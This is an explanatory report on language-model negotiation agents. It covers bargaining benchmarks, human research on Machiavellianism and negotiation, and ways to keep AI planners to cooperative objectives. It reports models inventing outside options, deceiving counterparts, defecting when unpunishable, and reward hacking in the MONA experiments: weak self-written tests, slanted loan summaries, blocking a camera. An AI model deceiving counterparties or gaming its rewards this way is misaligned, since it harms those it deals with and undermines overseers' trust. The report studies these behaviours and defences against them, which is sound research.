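Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2025, and later models might do better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models, most of them newer, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model haggled over a single price in 1,800 negotiations with a simulated counterparty, which followed fixed rules and had a hidden limit price, urgency and attitude. Because the researchers wrote these rules, they could calculate the best possible play by dynamic programming, a form of backward induction. That play is a best response to one simulated counterparty, so comparing models with it gives less evidence of how they would fare against someone who adapts.

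Every model except OpenAI's old GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 per cent of the deals worth making. Their average share of the surplus ranged from 0.52 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.69 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini got 0.19, less than the 0.39 achieved by a simple rule that always conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit. Once a deal is certain, haggling over one price only divides the surplus, so these differences almost entirely reflect how well each model claimed value. Newer versions were not always better at this. Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.66, slightly less than its predecessor.

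Erica Zhang and colleagues then gave each model better information and measured how much of the gap to the best possible play it closed. In one test the model received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterparty's hidden traits, and in another they told it the traits themselves.

| Model | Gap closed by exact probabilities | Further gap closed by the truth | Gap remaining |
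|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

(A negative gap remaining means that the model beat the reference calculation, which is approximate.)

Strong models could use the truth about a counterparty but gained little from accurate probabilities, and GPT-4o-mini could use neither. All 13 models earned less, by up to 0.063 of the surplus, when the counterparty's messages reflected its real attitude than when they revealed little. The researchers think the models conceded too much in response to friendly messages and played erratically in response to messages that applied pressure.

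These results are only partial evidence on whether Cosentino and colleagues' finding holds for stronger models. A seller who knows the buyer's limit price can ask for slightly less than that. Knowledge of the buyer's priorities among ten terms is harder to use, because the seller still has to put together a package and work out whether the buyer will accept it.

A similar test with card games shows what strong models can do when they don't have to infer an opponent's strategy. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote complete programs for playing 20 zero-sum betting games. Other models then played against the programs, sometimes after being shown the program's rules. Seeing the rules raised their winnings by an average of 0.72 chips a game. In five games small enough to solve exactly, the researchers scored play from 0 (the worst response to the program)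 to 1 (the best). Seeing the rules raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71, both to within sampling error of 1. Meta's much weaker Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 0.53.

A program's rules fully specify how it will respond, while a list of someone's priorities is only a starting point for predicting their responses. Together, the experiments suggest that strong models can find a best response to behaviour they know, but struggle to infer what someone will accept from what they want. The card programs also kept to their rules while the models exploited them, whereas a human counterparty would notice and respond.

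### Training for a better deal

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models to bargain for themselves. They began with a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models bought from and sold to one another. Each side had a hidden limit price, and in a third of the negotiations no price suited both. The best strategy was to open far from one's limit and then concede gradually. The model that did this as a seller got the largest share and the most deals, while the most accommodating buyer got the smallest share and the fewest. But the prompts had recommended aggressive opening offers, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed that advice.

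They then trained two small Qwen3 models, first to imitate transcripts of simulated negotiations and then with reinforcement learning against one fixed, stronger opponent. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deals but reduced the gain in share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensible refusals from deals that lost money.

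This training therefore improved the model's share or the number of deals, but not both. The effect on the other side can be large. Suppose a model keeps 20 per cent of a surplus of 100 and reaches a deal in 90 per cent of negotiations, so it averages 18 and its counterparties average 72. If training doubles its share to 40 per cent but lowers its deal rate to 60 per cent, it averages 24 and they average 36. A developer who looked only at the model's own earnings would count this as progress, even though the combined average has fallen from 90 to 60.

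It is less clear whether such training encourages deception. Bergemann and colleagues measured prices, concessions, shares and deal rates, none of which measures honesty. Their models could send free messages, and training on earnings rewards any message that raises them, true or false, as Park and colleagues argue about deception generally. The researchers could test for this in the same environment, since they know each side's true limit and could count false claims about it before and after training.

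They also suggest that untrained models bargain badly because general training rewards fluent and agreeable answers. This could also explain the behavior of the informed sellers in the car negotiations. A seller that learns what the buyer wants and grants it may lack the skill to demand something in return, or may be inclined to please.

Agents that learn from the results of earlier deals can also negotiate deals that turn out better after signing. In Kong, Yang and Hou's *TradeWar* (2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares once a year for five years. The simulation then carries out each agreement, subject to limits on what exporters can produce. An ordinary prompted model reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but scored only 57.1 on an index of economic health. An agent that remembered how earlier deals had turned out, and kept notes on its counterparties, scored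 68.8. Over 20 successive games its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that could not learn between games ended at 65.2.

Kong and colleagues chose the weights in the index themselves and did not compare the scores with an equilibrium, so it is hard to say how good 73.2 is. Their rules do show how a deal can create value for two parties at the expense of a third. If a country promises one supplier 30 per cent of its imports of a product, the other suppliers must divide the remaining 70 per cent. A researcher who studied only two-party deals would count the promise as value created and miss what the others lost.

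### From card games to contracts

Shadarevian and colleagues found that models that did better in betting games also tended to earn more in a negotiation. They ranked 12 models by their results in more than 40,000 matches across 50 betting games. Ten of the models then negotiated a contract with four issues, private values and free messages. The betting ranking correlated at 0.82 with the models' earnings in the negotiation, but only at 0.54 with the total value their deals created. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

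This suggests that skill at zero-sum games is more closely related to claiming value than to creating it. But with only 36 pairs of negotiation matches and ten models, the difference between 0.82 and 0.54 could be chance. The earnings measure also compared each player's payoff with the other's, so a model could score well by keeping its counterparty's payoff low, as the rivalrous planner did in the example with three deals.

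Better models might also be better at everything. Shadarevian and colleagues checked this by controlling for the models' LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes on chat answers. The ranking from the betting games still predicted results across six new games, including the negotiation, with a correlation of 0.90. For the negotiation alone, their published scores give a correlation of about 0.77 after the same adjustment. This is some evidence for a shared strategic skill, but it isn't strong, because LMArena ratings are a rough measure of general ability and a better measure of reasoning might account for more of the link.

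Scores from different negotiation tests do not always agree with each other either. Three models took part both in these games and in TERMS-Bench.

| Model | Betting games (chips per game above average) | Contract negotiation (relative earnings) | TERMS-Bench (share of surplus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.64 |

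GPT-5.4 did best of the three models in the contract negotiation and worst in TERMS-Bench. Gemma, a much weaker card player than Gemini, matched it at haggling over a price. The tests differ in the number of issues, the counterparty and the amount of reasoning allowed, and any of these could explain why GPT-5.4's rank changed. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a single "negotiation score" clearly cannot stand in for how a model would do against an adversary.

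The betting games reward bluffing, and players in the negotiation can mislead each other in their messages. Neither task measures whether a model can get a person to act against their own interests. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test manipulation separately, so their results cannot show whether negotiation scores predict it.

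## Whether good negotiators are also good manipulators: evidence from people

Psychologists have measured manipulativeness in people since the 1960s. If one ability lies behind both skills, people who manipulate well should also tend to negotiate well. Checking this requires keeping apart three things that everyday speech runs together:

- **The disposition to manipulate** is how willing someone is to deceive and exploit others.
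- **Skill at manipulation** is how often they succeed when they try.
- **Negotiation skill** is how much value they create and how much of it they claim.

Most studies measure the disposition and the results of a negotiation. Few measure how well anyone manipulates.

### A questionnaire about guile

Richard Christie and Florence Geis set out the standard measure of Machiavellianism, the disposition to manipulate others, in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). The trait is named after Niccolò Machiavelli, who advised Renaissance rulers on keeping power. The Mach-IV questionnaire has 20 items about a person's tactics with others, cynicism about human nature, and willingness to put results before morals (Shukla and Upadhyay, *Cold hearts and dark minds*, 2025). People score higher if they agree, for example, that it is best to hide one's real reasons unless there is something to gain by giving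 them.

The questionnaire measures what people approve of and admit to, so a clumsy liar can score high and a skilled one can score low by lying in the answers.

Christie and Geis also had people play games. In one, three players sat around ten one-dollar bills, and any two who agreed how to split the money could take it. High scorers on their Machiavellianism scale won much more than a third of the money on average, and low scorers much less. The psychologist James Shepperd summarises this early work as showing that high scorers use a wider variety of manipulative tactics and tend to be more persuasive in bargaining and in mock trials.

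The ten-dollar game rewards people for forming an alliance and leaving somebody out of it, as Diplomacy does. The total is fixed, so the game doesn't measure how well people create value. A later thesis, *The effects of Machiavellianism and locus of control on bargaining behavior*, found no difference among 90 participants in whom they allied with or how they divided the money. But it compared people high in Machiavellianism who thought outside forces controlled their lives with people low in it who thought they controlled their own. One trait could have cancelled out the other, so this isn't clearly a failure to replicate.

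Wilson, Near and Miller's *Machiavellianism* (1996) used the psychological research to test evolutionary ideas about whether manipulation brings an advantage. Later researchers cite this review for the finding that manipulative people often seem charming and astute, at least at first. A single short game covers only that first meeting, before anyone has had a chance to learn that a player breaks promises.

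### Whether manipulative people are cleverer

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people and found no significant link between intelligence, which seems likely to help with both negotiating and manipulating, and any of the "dark triad" traits. These traits are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy (a lack of remorse and fellow feeling, often with impulsiveness). The results supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that clever people are more manipulative because they can get away with it, nor the "compensatory" hypothesis, that less clever people manipulate because they cannot succeed in other ways.

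Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reached much the same conclusion from a newer set of studies, but found a very small negative link between psychopathy and intelligence. Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology online, found no link between IQ and Machiavellianism in its own sample, though people with higher IQs scored lower on narcissism. The table shows correlations with Machiavellianism, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

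| Compared with Machiavellianism | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (15 studies, 1,901 people) | 0.02 | Michels |
| Intelligence, students only | 0.08 | O'Boyle and colleagues |
| Intelligence, other adults | −0.04 | O'Boyle and colleagues |
| IQ (701 people) | −0.02 | Clearer Thinking |
| Understanding others' feelings, by self-report | −0.09 | Shukla and Upadhyay |
| Sharing others' feelings, by self-report | −0.29 | Shukla and Upadhyay |

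A correlation of 0.02 means that intelligence accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in Machiavellianism. However, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a later meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that found a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The studies that Michels combined are also consistent with a weak correlation of up to about 0.07.

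The empathy figures are harder to interpret. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a review of the same question, reports that about 80 per cent of studies found that more Machiavellian people rated themselves worse at understanding others. Shukla and Upadhyay point out, however, that self-reported empathy reflects people's desire to empathise more than their ability. Someone who doesn't care what others feel may rate themselves low on empathy and still be good at guessing those feelings.

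Michels sees no convincing evidence that high scorers carry out the careful, complex plans that the word "Machiavellian" suggests. The questionnaires therefore identify people who are willing to manipulate but seem about as clever as everyone else. This does not show whether skilled manipulators are also skilled negotiators.

### Thinking like the other side, or feeling for it

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to measuring foresight itself. It distinguishes perspective-taking, which is working out what another person thinks and wants, from empathy, which is connecting with what that person feels. Perspective-taking should improve a negotiator's model of how the other side will respond. Empathy may also change the negotiator's objective, because someone who feels for the other side may want it to do well.

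In their first experiment, 35 pairs of MBA students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the buyer needed managers, and the seller would need a job after a long sailing trip, so a lower price with a job offer suited both. Twenty-four pairs found a deal of this kind. Pairs who described themselves as better at perspective-taking found one more often, though only the buyer's score mattered.

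This result is fragile. The link for pairs only just reached the usual standard of significance, and the analysis included eight factors with only 35 outcomes. The students also rated themselves a week after negotiating, when those who had found the hidden deal had some reason to think they were perceptive.

The second experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning buyers different instructions. Of the buyers told only to focus on their own role, 9 of 23 reached a deal (39 per cent), compared with 15 of 28 told to imagine what the seller was feeling (54 per cent) and 19 of 25 told to consider the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes (76 per cent). The gap between 39 and 76 per cent is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 54 and 76 could be. Sellers felt best treated by the buyers told to imagine their feelings, whom they rated 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for those told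 to consider their thoughts and 5.0 for those told to focus on their own role.

The successful instruction directed buyers to the seller's reasons for selling, and the solution depended on those reasons. The experiment therefore shows that thinking about a counterparty's aims helps negotiators find deals. It is weaker evidence of how much natural talent for such thinking matters.

The third experiment measured creating value and claiming value separately. In 73 pairs, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues, each worth points. The bonus, for example, was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and holiday time was the other way round. If they met halfway on both issues, each would get 2,800 points. If each gave way on the issue they cared less about, each would get 4,000. Only the recruiters received special instructions.

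| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Recruiter's share | Pairs reaching the maximum of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 50.3% | 12% |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 43.5% | 22% |
| Imagine what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 51.2% | 40% |

Galinsky and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking helps people both create and claim value. The evidence for creating value is good. Perspective-takers' pairs earned 1,189 more points than control pairs, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

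The evidence that perspective-taking helps recruiters claim a larger share is much weaker. Perspective-takers earned 705 more points than control recruiters, but their share hardly rose. At the control group's share of 50.3 per cent, the larger joint total alone would have given them about 600 of those points. The published test of the recruiters' own gains holds the candidates' points constant. When candidates have the same score, a recruiter who earns more has reached a larger joint total, so this comes close to testing value creation a second time. Without the adjustment, the 705-point difference is about one standard error, and chance could easily account for it.

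Compared with the control group, the empathic recruiters ended with 423 fewer points and their candidates with 1,173 more, so their deals were worth 750 more in total. The recruiters' loss could be chance, but it fits earlier work that Galinsky and colleagues cite, in which people who felt empathy cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma even when they knew the other player had already defected. The language models that learned what a car buyer wanted and then gave way behaved more like these empathic recruiters than like the perspective-takers.

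Galinsky and colleagues suggest that a negotiator would get the best individual result by taking the perspective of an opponent who feels empathy. They did not test this pairing, but a manipulator might profit from a kind person in this way.

### When foresight serves the one who has it

Perspective-taking can also make people greedier. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman reported in 2006 that people who considered their rivals' point of view judged that they deserved less, but then took more, because they expected the others to be selfish and acted first. Even a fair-minded person has a reason to take more if they predict that others will.

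*When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) followed up the petrol-station work with four studies. People who were better at perspective-taking did better in a war game that depended on reading an opponent's intentions. Empathy was more useful in a game about forming coalitions, where players had to notice who got on with whom. This is some of the most direct evidence from people that the same skill helps in both fighting and bargaining, but three of the paper's four researchers had also worked on the 2008 paper, so it is not an independent check.

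The findings are different when actual skill is tested. *Sense and sensibility* measured how accurately people recognised emotions, then had them negotiate as employee and recruiter. People who did better on the test reached deals worth more in total, and their counterparts earned more. General intelligence made no difference to the results.

Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010), in *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*, looked for people who use such insight to mislead. A later paper on the game, *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, gives the rules for each of its 60 rounds:

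1. A computer tells the buyer what an object is worth to them, from 1 to 10.
2. The buyer suggests a price to the seller, who does not know the object's value.
3. The seller names a price.
4. If that price is below the value, the seller receives the price and the buyer receives the difference. Otherwise both get nothing.

The players did not learn whether a trade went through, so the seller could judge the buyer only by the pattern of the buyer's price suggestions. There were three types of buyer. Incrementalists suggested higher prices for more valuable objects, which was fairly honest. Conservatives suggested low prices whatever the value. Strategists suggested high prices for cheap objects and low prices for valuable ones.

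Suppose five objects are worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to a buyer, and a trusting seller charges whatever price the buyer suggests. An incrementalist who suggests half the value pays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each side earns 15. A strategist suggests the same five prices in reverse order. The two least valuable objects go unsold, but the strategist earns 3, 6 and 9 on the others, for a total of 18, while the seller earns 6. The seller sees each price from 1 to 5 suggested once in both cases, so cannot tell the two buyers apart. By misleading the seller, the strategist earns 3 more than the incrementalist, but the combined earnings of buyer and seller fall by 6.

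This trick requires predicting what the seller will conclude from a whole series of messages. According to National Geographic's *The signature of the bluffing brain*, a brain region called the temporoparietal junction was more active in strategists when the object was more valuable, which is when misjudging the seller would cost them the most. The object's value made no difference to the region's activity in the other two types. Researchers associate this region with thinking about other people's minds, but it also does other things, so the scans are consistent with strategists modelling the seller but don't prove that they were.

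Bhatt and colleagues define strategic deception as the ability and the willingness to manipulate others' beliefs, but their game cannot show which of the two a player lacks. An incrementalist may have seen the trick and chosen not to use it. The later paper refers readers to the 2010 study for details of its 76 participants, so it seems to analyse the same people and adds little independent support.

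### Ruthless negotiators

A 2015 study by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues suggests that bargaining and manipulation don't fully overlap, since ruthless people may be worse at creating value. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and "Dark" Personality Traits*, business students negotiated the sale of a family business and filled in personality questionnaires two months later. Those who scored high on psychopathy claimed more value than others, but did worse where the negotiation called for cooperation. Machiavellianism did not predict who claimed more.

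*Personality Correlates of Machiavellianism* (Skinner, 1988) found that people with high Machiavellianism scores also scored higher on psychopathy, so callousness may have helped these students claim value more than cunning did. A negotiator who does not mind disappointing the other side can hold out longer without any special insight.

Callous people may also find it harder to keep an agreement going. Testori, Kempf and colleagues, in *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, had 314 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma online. Players with poor impulse control, one part of psychopathy, were less likely to keep cooperating from one round to the next. They were no less likely to return to cooperation after a defection, and they cooperated about as much overall. The effect is modest and has more to do with patience than with misjudging the other player.

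Researchers who studied brain activity during trust games make a similar suggestion, which PsyPost reports in *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust*. They interpret the brain signals to mean that people with strong psychopathic traits understand perfectly well that others expect cooperation, and use mental effort to override the norm. If they are right, these people's model of how others will respond is intact, but their objective is different.

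Other studies measure only people's inclination to use manipulative tactics. PsyPost's *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations* covers research that asked 283 managers in India about their personalities and about tactics such as false promises and misrepresenting facts. Because each manager answered both sets of questions, some of the link between personality and tactics may show only that managers who admit to dark traits also admit to dark tactics. The research also cannot show whether the tactics worked.

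### One ability, turned by motive

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) combined many studies and found that intelligence, emotional intelligence and several personality traits all predicted negotiation results on multiple measures. This overturned researchers' long-held view that personal traits mattered little in negotiation. The finding on intelligence outweighs the null result in *Sense and sensibility* because the latter is a single study.

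Along with the work of O'Boyle and Michels, this is evidence against the idea that negotiation skill and manipulativeness go together. Intelligence helps people negotiate, and intelligent people are about as manipulative as others. If one person in ten is very good at reading others, one in ten is highly manipulative, and the two traits are unrelated, then about one person in a hundred has both. Most people who read others well would then not be highly manipulative, but highly manipulative people would be as likely as anyone else to read others well.

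The experiments best fit the idea that negotiation and manipulation use a shared ability, which people apply according to their motives. Working out what the other side thinks helped MBA students find deals and helped players win a war game, and strategists used something similar to mislead sellers. Instructions to empathise changed who benefited from a deal. However, much of this evidence would also fit a separate skill for each task. None of these studies tested the same people's skill at both creating value and manipulating, so they cannot show that one ability produces both.

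Negotiation scores are also an imprecise measure of skill, because the result depends on the partner and on luck. Suppose half the variation in negotiation scores, and 70 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores, reflects lasting differences between people. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as only about 0.3 (0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.7)), and a small study could miss it. Weak results from one-off games are therefore poor evidence that no link exists.

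A better design has each person negotiate with several others. *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, describes a study by Hillary Elfenbein and colleagues in which nearly 150 MBA students each negotiated with every other member of their group of four or five. The researchers scored each student on both creating and claiming value. Adding a task that rewards deceiving the same partners would test directly whether the same ability underlies negotiation and manipulation, provided the researchers also measured intelligence.

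Most of these experiments used business students who had learned or were learning to negotiate. The students often knew their partners, and few had much at stake. Someone who wouldn't cheat a classmate for points might still cheat a stranger when a house is at stake. The manipulators of most interest, such as fraudsters and coup plotters, seldom take part in university studies, and those who do have strong reason to give false answers.

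### What carries over to AI systems

In studies of people, manipulativeness is unrelated to intelligence, but a training process could still produce both at once. Rewarding a negotiating model for its earnings might do so. The human studies also cover a narrow range of ability, so they cannot show what would happen if one side read people far better than any person can.

The experiments on instructions may carry over better to language models. A few sentences in a student's briefing changed how much the other side got, just as the wording of a prompt can change how a model bargains. But whatever the briefing said, the student still had a conscience and a reputation among classmates. A model's habits from training might have a similar effect, though the studies of people don't measure how strong it would be.

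Of the methods used to study people, questionnaires such as the Mach-IV carry over least well to language models. A prompt can change a model's answers, and those answers are an even weaker guide to behavior than a person's answers would be. But researchers can run one model through the recruiter's negotiation thousands of times. They can change its objective while leaving its abilities alone, add a chance to mislead the candidate, and count how often the model takes it.

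## Keeping a planner to cooperative objectives

Experimenters benefit from being able to change a model's objective, but this is awkward for a developer who wants a planner that can search for settlements but not for ways to defeat people. In the example with three deals, A's planner used a list of moves, a prediction of B's reply to each one, and an objective. Anyone who can replace the objective can use the same moves and predictions against B.

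How easy it is to keep a planner to cooperative objectives depends on the planner. Sokota and colleagues had to train new networks before Ataraxos could play each new game, whereas a general-purpose language model takes much of its objective from a prompt. Training can also change a model's inclinations without much effect on its skill. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models differed little in how they competed and coordinated, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI's models the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A customer therefore could not assume that the next version of a cooperative model would also be cooperative.

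A developer can also restrict the moves the planner may make, the information it has about the other side, how far ahead it plans, and how much its behavior may differ from what people do.

### Joint gain and permitted moves

The table shows what A's planner does in the example under two objectives and two sets of moves. The planner can either only make offers to B, or also spend 1 to cut B's outside option from 2 to 0.

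| Objective | Planner may make the cut | Planner may only make offers to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's own payoff | cut, then offer Z: (7,1) | offer X: (6,4) |
| Joint gain | offer Y: (5,6) | offer Y: (5,6) |

A planner that maximises joint gain offers Y whether it measures the gain by the total payoff or by the Nash product. It has no reason to make the cut, which lowers both measures. A gets 5 where a selfish planner would get 7, so A's owner always has a reason to change the objective.

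Limiting the moves stops a selfish planner from making the cut but not from bargaining hard. It offers X, and B gets 4 instead of 6. The limit is still useful as a second safeguard. If someone replaces the joint-gain objective with a selfish one, B loses 5 when the cut is available and 2 when it is not. Software outside the planner can also enforce the limit, so changing the objective doesn't remove it.

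It is hard to say which moves are harmless. A cut B's outside option by buying out B's only other customer, which it could have done by making that customer an offer. A planner that may make proposals to anyone can therefore still cut B's outside option. A's owner could also buy out the customer without using the planner, then tell the planner that B's outside option is now 0. The planner would then offer Z, having only made offers.

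If the planner can attach a message to its offer, the message can contain a threat or a lie. Cicero's designers tried to keep its messages honest, but Cicero still gained by staying silent before an attack. *AI Finds A Way* reports that it sometimes also stopped replying when an ally turned down its plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

Tight limits work best where engineers understand the setting well, as when a program manages a data centre's workload. Elsewhere there are usually many routes to the same result, and a list of permitted moves that blocks every route will also exclude useful moves. For example, a planner that can only make offers to B cannot look for a better customer for A or insure A against threats.

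A joint-gain objective also has to specify whose gain counts. Suppose two bidders value a painting at 10 and 7. If they compete, the price rises to about 7 and the winner gains about 3. A planner that maximises the bidders' joint gain would keep the lower bidder out and buy the painting for almost nothing, for a gain of nearly 10. Dafoe and colleagues list collusion of this kind among the dangers of cooperative skill. Adding the seller's payoff to the total would not prevent it, because the total is 10 at any price, so the planner would also need a rule for sharing the total.

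### Trusting what the parties declare

Another way to keep a planner from plotting is to give it no model of how the other parties respond. Each party declares its payoffs and its outside option, and a neutral program picks the deal with the largest Nash product. The program has no information about what frightens a party or which mistakes that party tends to make, so nobody can use the program to exploit those fears or mistakes.

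However, the program has to rely on the outside options the parties declare. Suppose A declares an outside option of 5.5 instead of its true 2. The program drops Y, which would give A only 5, and chooses X, so A gains 1 by lying. B could have protected itself by declaring an outside option of 5, which rules out X. But if both parties exaggerate, no deal is left and each gets 2, so the parties are playing Chicken.

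Language models make such claims without being told to. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented outside options when they bargained, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all. In *Four Bridges* (2026), an agent with private information could reveal it or deny having it. Every frontier model tested deceived the others, at rates from 6 to 100 per cent, with an average of 73 per cent. The researchers designed the game to bring out deception, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

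Lying does not always get a negotiator a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. In some negotiations one side knew both limit prices, while the other knew only its own limit and the range the other side's could fall in. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. The informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, yet the uninformed side got the better deal. When only the seller knew both prices, the buyer kept 58 to 70 per cent of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to the informed side giving ground towards the other's ambitious opening offer. A program that accepts every declaration as fact would not resist in this way.

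A designer can build a broker that makes honesty each party's best policy, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, under their conditions, such a broker with no outside money has to refuse some deals that would benefit both sides. The designer also has to work out the most profitable lie for every kind of party and make it unprofitable, so designing the broker requires the adversarial reasoning that the developer removed from the planner. This is still an improvement, because the designer can do that reasoning once and in public, and the finished program does not need to study any particular person.

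Checking the declarations would make some of this reasoning unnecessary. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations may help honest parties more than deceivers. But to prove its outside option, B has to reveal who its other customer is. If A learns this, it knows whom to buy out.

### The risk to a trusting bargainer

A planner that cannot model how to exploit other agents may fail to detect when one is exploiting it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a seller against a buyer that received no training. With one of their two training methods, the average price rose above the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so the buyer lost money by trading.

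A simple rule against paying more than one's limit would have prevented that loss without a model of the seller. But the rule only keeps a party from doing worse than its outside option, and A's cut makes B's outside option worse. To protect itself, B would have to foresee the cut and sign a contract with its other customer first. A planner that can only search for settlements might be a good choice for A's role, where it protects B from A, but a poor choice for B's.

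Too much suspicion is also harmful. In *Four Bridges*, honest agents had less effect on the result because the others doubted them. *Four Bridges* also compared two methods that reduced deception equally well. One produced longer warnings, which agents believed more often than the second method's shorter warnings, which they sometimes doubted. An honest planner therefore also benefits from predicting what its listeners will believe.

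### Short-sighted training

The cut benefits A only in combination with the offer that follows it, because the cut alone loses A 1 and B refuses Z without it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to train an agent so that it doesn't learn combinations like this unless an overseer approves of each step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions by

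reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps

With MONA it learns from

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Ordinary training would teach A to make the cut, because the 7 from the finished deal is credited to the earlier step. Under MONA the cut scores −1 plus whatever the overseer adds. An overseer who regards buying out B's customer as good business will still teach A to do it, so someone could now change what A learns by changing the overseer's judgement.

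Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to get past its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its scores rose while its code did badly on a separate, stricter set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and better on the strict ones.
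- **Judging loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't.
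- **Moving boxes.** A simple program had to push one box into a hole, and could earn more by first blocking a camera. In the version with a neural network, ordinary training led it to cheat 91.5 per cent of the time. With MONA it never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

The researchers kept these tests to a few steps or a very small world so that they could see the cheating. They also describe the method's limits. It does not prevent a harmful act that is rewarded within a single step. If one step covers a whole negotiation, the agent will learn the cut followed by Z, because that earns 7 and X earns 6. The agent also still gains by misleading the overseer about the current step. And it gives up good moves that the overseer cannot understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time.

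The agent began hacking again when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. In the loan task, they gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on the quality of the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would respond to nationality. The overseer's approval therefore has to come from judgement, which in practice will be imperfect. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the box task with one that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to learn to cheat.

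Short-sightedness is a particular disadvantage in bargaining because it makes agreements hard to keep. In the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that counts only the current round will always break an agreement unless the overseer's reward for keeping it exceeds the 2 it gains by defecting. Some models' cooperation seems to depend on future rounds. Affonso found that Google's newest models cooperated throughout a repeated game but always defected once nobody could punish them, while Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

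Planning only a short way ahead also hurts performance on ordinary tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) had language models answer questions by following links through a network of facts. When the models picked whichever step looked best at the time, accuracy dropped quickly as the number of steps needed increased. Most of the loss in accuracy came from early choices that looked good but didn't lead to the answer, and looking a few steps ahead helped.

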